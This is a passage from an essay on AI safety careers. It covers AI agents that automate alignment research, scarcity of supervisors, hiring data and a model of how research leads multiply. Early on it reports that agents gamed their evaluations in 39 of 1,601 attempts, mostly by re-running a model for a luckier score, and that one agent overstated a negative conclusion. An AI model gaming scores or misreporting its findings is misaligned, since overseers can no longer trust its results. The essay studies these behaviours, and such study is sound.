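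For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, slightly less than the roughly three years after which the nine leads typically began directing others. They offered ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both raised the score and left the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues also started agents from a human idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well.

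The contest favoured the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, would be about one standard deviation above. Chance can't fully explain the agents' result, because their top methods also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

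People made the scores possible by picking the ten behaviours, checking the benchmarks and deciding which side effects would disqualify a method. It mattered that they chose several varied benchmarks, because methods that the agents tuned on a single one did not generalise. People also have to watch for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent re-ran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

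### Where agents still fail

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) took the main questions from two papers under review at NeurIPS and not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a table of data has drifted from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and money for computing. The papers' original authors then marked its work as conference reviewers would.

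The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

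Some of the agents' mistakes resemble those Nanda sees in beginners. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, under 4% of its time. The agent working on tables abandoned six approaches in 14 hours on little evidence, then argued that no such detector could exist. Its AI reviewers returned a "Weak Reject" ten times in a row, and it responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

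Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, another attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, so these findings about what agents can't do may soon be out of date.

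The two studies suggest that how well agents do depends more on the speed of feedback than on whether the task involves taste. Choosing a training method takes some taste, and the agents did it well when they got a score for each choice after about half an hour. A person spending eight hours on each idea would need 150 working days to match their 150 attempts. Experts judged whole papers only at the end. Agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback earlier, and the reviewers raised many of the experts' objections, but they mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues think that reliable AI reviewers could drive quick progress in training agents. They can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

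Chen and colleagues expect the same limit in their own work. Harder alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Other failures may have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks with no clear right answer, people and agents may overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

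For now, a lead still has to decide which failures matter, turn them into tests that agents can use, and recognise when a line of work should stop. Picking methods to try against an existing test is less likely to remain the lead's job, since researchers with about as much experience as the new leads did no better at it than the agents. Many beginners also start to learn taste by making this sort of choice.

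### What directing agents teaches

A beginner who works with agents can practise some of a lead's tasks very early, such as stating a question clearly enough to hand it over, dividing the work and deciding whether to believe the results. Nanda suggested in 2025 that people treat language models like "a bunch of not-very-competent interns", which is close to what a new supervisor has to manage. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for their agents and $150 an hour for their human researchers, so a beginner can afford to make mistakes with agents. Directing agents doesn't make anyone a research lead by the strict definition, which requires leading other researchers, and it gives no practice at noticing that a colleague is discouraged or wants a project of their own.

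Agents could also produce project results sooner. If they cut the engineering in a twelve-week project from eight weeks to two, ten projects would take 60 weeks instead of 120. The speedup is smaller if the beginner learns whether a project was worthwhile only from other researchers' reactions, which take as long as before.

A more serious problem is that beginners can learn the wrong lesson from agents. When the agent working on tables concluded that no detector could work, Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on the question, called the reasoning "a huge leap". A beginner might have accepted the conclusion, dropped a good idea and learned to avoid similar ones. The mistake would be hard to discover later, because nobody would have finished the project. A mentor who looks at the evidence before a beginner abandons an idea could prevent this with little effort.

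AI tools may also reduce the number of jobs in which beginners have this kind of mentor. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or by late 2030 at the latest, and to place more value on research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. Nanda and Sam Marks both started out under experienced researchers. If employers stop hiring people to run experiments, beginners may finish projects faster but have fewer chances to watch an experienced lead choose which projects to do.

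## Scarce supervisors, hiring and vacancies

Jobs under an experienced lead would be scarce even without AI tools, because the field has too few experienced leads. MATS Research heard this repeatedly in 23 interviews in late 2025. Many talented juniors were arriving, but even organisations with money to hire them often held back, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, calls the results a synthesis of impressions, and they include no figure for how many juniors one senior can manage. MATS also chose which organisations to approach and trains the fellows they hire, which may have influenced what it noticed.

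### What employers ask for

Employers who can't spare a supervisor look for people who need little supervision. According to MATS Research, these are usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute right away. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, similarly found in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that hiring managers struggled most to find people who could "own and lead work independently". MATS and BlueDot may have interviewed some of the same people.

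This lengthens the path for anyone who hasn't yet had a supervised job. Researchers normally learn to work independently in their first jobs, but these employers want independence before hiring. Applicants have to acquire it during a doctorate, on a grant or in one fellowship after another, and that time already counts towards their years since entry.

Employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from interviews, degrees or even published papers. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A newcomer therefore needs to spend months working with someone whose judgement employers already know. Someone who did equally good work under a supervisor from outside the field may have to do another project within it.

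Interviewees said that three-month fellowship projects often didn't distinguish independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision. A fellow who ran a clever experiment because the mentor hinted at it looks much like one who thought of it alone. The MATS extension gives fellows more time to show that they can work independently, but it also delays their first job.

Headcount rules at some larger organisations force good fellows to wait or go elsewhere even when a team has time for them. Frontier companies largely fill the jobs of building safety techniques into products with their own engineers, who already know the code, so a fellow can usually join only on the research side.

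People who get a research job tend to work on somebody else's questions. Technical employers mostly wanted iterators, who run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and that work delays the choices about what to research that would make someone independent. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors, who start new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the experiments. If they are right, employers will soon want more people who can start new agendas, a skill their junior jobs teach late.

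Job advertisements show a similar preference for experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open posts collected directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven posts stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. The nine research leads took about three years from entering alignment to directing others, so a typical one might have fallen short of that median when first given a team. The comparison is loose, because the senior posts include chiefs of staff and directors, and employers may count experience from other fields.

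80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) drew on responses from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough to get a job, except in technical AI research.

### More fellows than posts

Fellowships are meanwhile training many people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The figure comes from the author's own research, then unpublished, and the author had been around the field for only four months. The number of separate people is lower because some do several fellowships.

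There are far fewer new jobs than fellows. If technical safety has about 600 full-time equivalents and grows by 21% a year, it adds about 126 posts a year. If the true total is twice as high, as one critic of that count suggested, it adds about 250, or one for every nine fellows, before counting replacements for people who leave. Many fellows will go back to a degree, work on policy or live on a grant, so they won't all compete for these posts. But MATS's figure is that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety, and that rate can't hold for all the 2026 fellowships unless the field is much bigger than these counts, because it would mean at least 1,600 new people in a year.

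Fellowships are still hard to get into. By the same author's figures, many accept under 3% of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for. A shortage of supervisors can't explain those empty places.

MATS also had more mentor applicants than it needed. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. A panel of twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged seven or more, and some of those between five and seven to keep a variety of research. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows, or about two fellows per mentor. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor.

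These figures can fit with what employers said, because a mentor gives a fellow only a little time each week for a few months, while an employer takes on a new hire for years and can't easily undo a mistake. The shortage may also be of people whom others trust to supervise, who are fewer than those who would like to.

### A model of supervision

A simple model helps show how far supervision limits the number of leads. If each lead trains s juniors over T years, and a fraction f of them become leads, there will be 1 + sf leads for every original one after T years. The number of leads therefore grows at an annual rate of (1 + sf)^(1/T) − 1.

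If each lead supervises four juniors, training takes four years, and a quarter of juniors become leads, each lead produces one new lead every four years. The number of leads then doubles every four years, or grows about 19% a year. This assumes that no lead leaves, every junior place is always full, nobody arrives from another science ready to lead, and new leads supervise as well as experienced ones from their first day.

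| Case | s | f | T | Growth in leads per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 19% |
| Twice as many juniors per lead | 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 32% |
| Twice the share become leads | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 32% |
| Half the training time | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 41% |
| Half as many juniors per lead | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 11% |
| Half the share become leads | 4 | 0.125 | 4 | 11% |
| Twice the training time | 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 9% |

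Training time matters most. Doubling s or f turns 1 + sf into 1 + 2sf. Halving T fits two rounds of training into the same four years, which gives (1 + sf)², or 1 + 2sf + (sf)². The extra (sf)² comes from the juniors whom the new leads train in the second round, and it makes little difference when sf is small.

T may also be the hardest term to change on its own. A junior who trains for two years instead of four sees fewer projects succeed or fail, so f would probably fall too. If f halved along with T, growth would be about 22% a year, barely faster than in the starting case.

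The evidence is weakest for f, the share of juniors who become leads. The only rough guide is that 10% of MATS alumni co-founded something, but most of these fellows didn't spend four years under one lead. If f were 10% and the other terms stayed the same, the number of leads would grow by 9% a year. If the number of juniors kept growing by 21% a year, a lead with four juniors today would have about six in four years. For the number of leads to grow as fast as the number of juniors, 29% of juniors would have to become leads.

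Departures widen the gap. If a quarter of the leads left during the four years, growth in the starting case would drop from 19% to 15%. Lateral entrants can make up some of the difference, and organisations can make up more by promoting people early.

### Vacancies

The shortage of leads is an advantage for someone who already has a job in the field. If the number of lead posts grows by a fraction r each year, a fraction d of leads leave, and each lead has s juniors, then (r + d)/s lead posts open each year per junior. With 21% growth, an assumed 10% of leads leaving, and four juniors per lead, there are enough openings each year for about 8% of juniors. If the field grew by only 3% a year and the other figures stayed the same, there would be enough for about 3%.

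Larger teams therefore train more people who could lead, but they leave fewer lead posts for each of them. With eight juniors per lead, the yearly chance of an opening falls from 8% to 4%, even though the number of leads grows faster in the first model.

When a post falls vacant, the organisation has to choose from whoever is available. Nanda took over his team "despite having no management experience", according to Wiblin's introduction to their interview, though he had mentored junior researchers outside his job. Andrew Draganov's rise was more abrupt. He was taking part in LASR Labs, the short research programme, when Arcadia Impact brought him in to help apply for money from the UK AI Security Institute. His duties grew, the application succeeded, and he became research lead of a new team of eight. He and Arcadia's co-director, Erin Robertson, describe this in *Learnings from starting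 an AI safety research team* (2026), and call it highly unusual that seven researchers started at the same time.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that when an organisation can't find a new leader, a researcher who doesn't want the job may take it out of duty. Outsiders then see a filled post and can't tell there was a shortage.

### What early promotion costs

Ben Kuhn switched between engineering and management three times before he settled on management. He described his mistakes in a talk at Anthropic and later in an essay. He managed software engineers, but a new research lead is likely to face the same problems, some of them worse.

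As an engineer, Kuhn could build something and watch people use it within a day or two, but as a manager he might hear three weeks later that his advice had helped, or never hear at all. He was demotivated for about a year, until he learned to judge his own work. A new research lead gets the same slow feedback on managing people, and also waits months to learn whether the team's projects were good choices.

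He also found that he couldn't split his attention. With only a few people to manage, he still had hours free for programming, but he put his best thinking into software design when his team's problems needed it more. He eventually took on only programming that nobody was waiting for. A research lead who did the same would give up most of their own experiments. Since organisations tend to promote people who are good at research, early promotion means the field loses some of the research they would have done.

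Kuhn also found it hard to judge how closely to supervise. He had read that managers shouldn't micromanage, so he asked a junior engineer to design a new feature and left him to it. A few days later, the engineer was floundering. Kuhn wrote the design himself, the engineer built it, and the project went much better. He now adjusts his supervision to how much experience the person has with the specific task, and asks them what help they want.

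Some managers make the opposite mistake. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager who has researchers send their goals every morning, report on them every evening and make slides for a weekly meeting. The researchers dislike this and are unlikely to learn to plan their own work, so in the model either mistake would lower f.

Kuhn also put off hard conversations, and at first convinced himself that people who were doing badly were doing well enough. His manager, who was very good at these conversations, coached him through the first few. Kuhn thinks most companies give new managers much less support than new engineers. A lead at a young nonprofit may have nobody more experienced to ask.

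Suppose half of all leads are new, and their juniors become leads half as often as other leads' juniors. The average f then drops from 25% to about 19%, and the number of leads grows by 15% a year instead of 19%. That is still better than leaving the posts empty, since an empty post trains nobody. But the model leaves out the harm a bad supervisor can do, such as driving good people out of the field.

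### Research managers

A research manager can take over part of a lead's work. At MATS, a mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week by default and talk only about research, according to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*. The research manager helps with everything else, including goals, conflicts, career plans and sleep.

Cameron Holmes, who managed research at MATS in London in 2025, writes in *About my Job* that each fellow took about half an hour of meetings and an hour of follow-up a week. A mentor who also did this work would spend two hours a week on each fellow instead of half an hour, so supervising four fellows with a research manager would take the mentor as much time as supervising one without. The actual time saved is smaller, because a mentor without a research manager would skip much of this work.

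In the model, research managers raise s. They probably have less effect on f, because research guidance still comes mainly from the mentor. Holmes did try to challenge fellows' plans, having found that too much support and too little criticism early in a project can lead someone to run uninformative experiments.

Good research managers are hard to find. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Kidd calls the role a "substantial bottleneck", partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Experienced project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. Holmes, for example, had studied aerospace engineering and worked in technology jobs in finance for ten years. Unlike promoting a researcher, hiring people like this adds supervision without taking anyone away from research.

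Research managers seldom seem to go on to set a research agenda. MATS's job advert *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)* says that some have gone on to lead teams of research managers, and its *Senior Research Manager* advert says a first team usually has three or four people. Holmes became a team lead, which left less than half the working week for fellows, and then moved to a research management post at the UK AI Security Institute. *Advice for budding research managers coaches* recommends research management as a career in its own right, and its author dislikes doing research.

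This route may be better preparation for running an organisation. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. It found that leadership posts most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research skills mattered little. Someone who takes this route can become senior and influential without choosing a research question.

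A researcher who works as a research manager for a few months could still learn from seeing how several projects turn out at once, as a mentor does, but would learn less from each project because a research manager doesn't make the choices. None of the nine leads is known to have worked as a research manager, but there can't have been many such jobs when most of them entered the field.

### What the interviewees proposed

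The employers MATS Research interviewed wanted better ways to judge candidates, and some wanted to watch people for longer, in realistic conditions, before hiring them. This would give employers the best evidence of independence, but it would add months to the path of everyone they assessed, including those who had already shown enough independence in three months. It would help most if employers used the extra evidence to hire people they now turn down for lack of proof.

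Others proposed four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would reduce research output. If three months is too short to reveal independence, four weeks is too short as well. A short trial can still show whether someone works well in a particular organisation, and it would give people without a known mentor a chance to be seen. It would suit someone who has just finished a fellowship better than someone who would have to leave a job for it.

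Arcadia used a much cheaper test, paying 50 applicants about $200 each, or $10,000 in all, to spend four hours writing a research proposal. It graded the proposals anonymously. Applicants had to identify a gap in current safety research, explain how they would approach it and say how they would spread the results. This tests whether they can choose a research question, which a fellow working on a mentor's agenda may never have to do. Draganov thinks the test and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the full process, and that interviews mainly helped to judge fit. He wrote this when his team had only just started, so he couldn't yet check that judgement against the researchers' later work.

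The third proposal was a standard report from each mentor on a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would add no time to the path, because the mentor has already spent months watching the fellow. But employers would need to know how generous each mentor is. MATS mentors have tended to rate the fellows they picked highly, so a high score is weak evidence by itself. If a mentor takes two fellows at a time, it would also take several rounds before employers had enough past reports to compare with how the fellows turned out. Asking mentors to rank each fellow against earlier ones would help, but only with mentors who have had enough fellows to compare.

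None of these proposals would add a supervisor, but a suggestion from Nanda might. He told 80,000 Hours that newcomers looking for a mentor should approach junior researchers, including people who joined his team in the past six months, because they have more time and can often mentor a beginner quite well. An organisation could arrange this by assigning each recent hire one fellow to mentor. The hire would then make some of a new manager's mistakes with only one person, while their own lead was still there to notice them.
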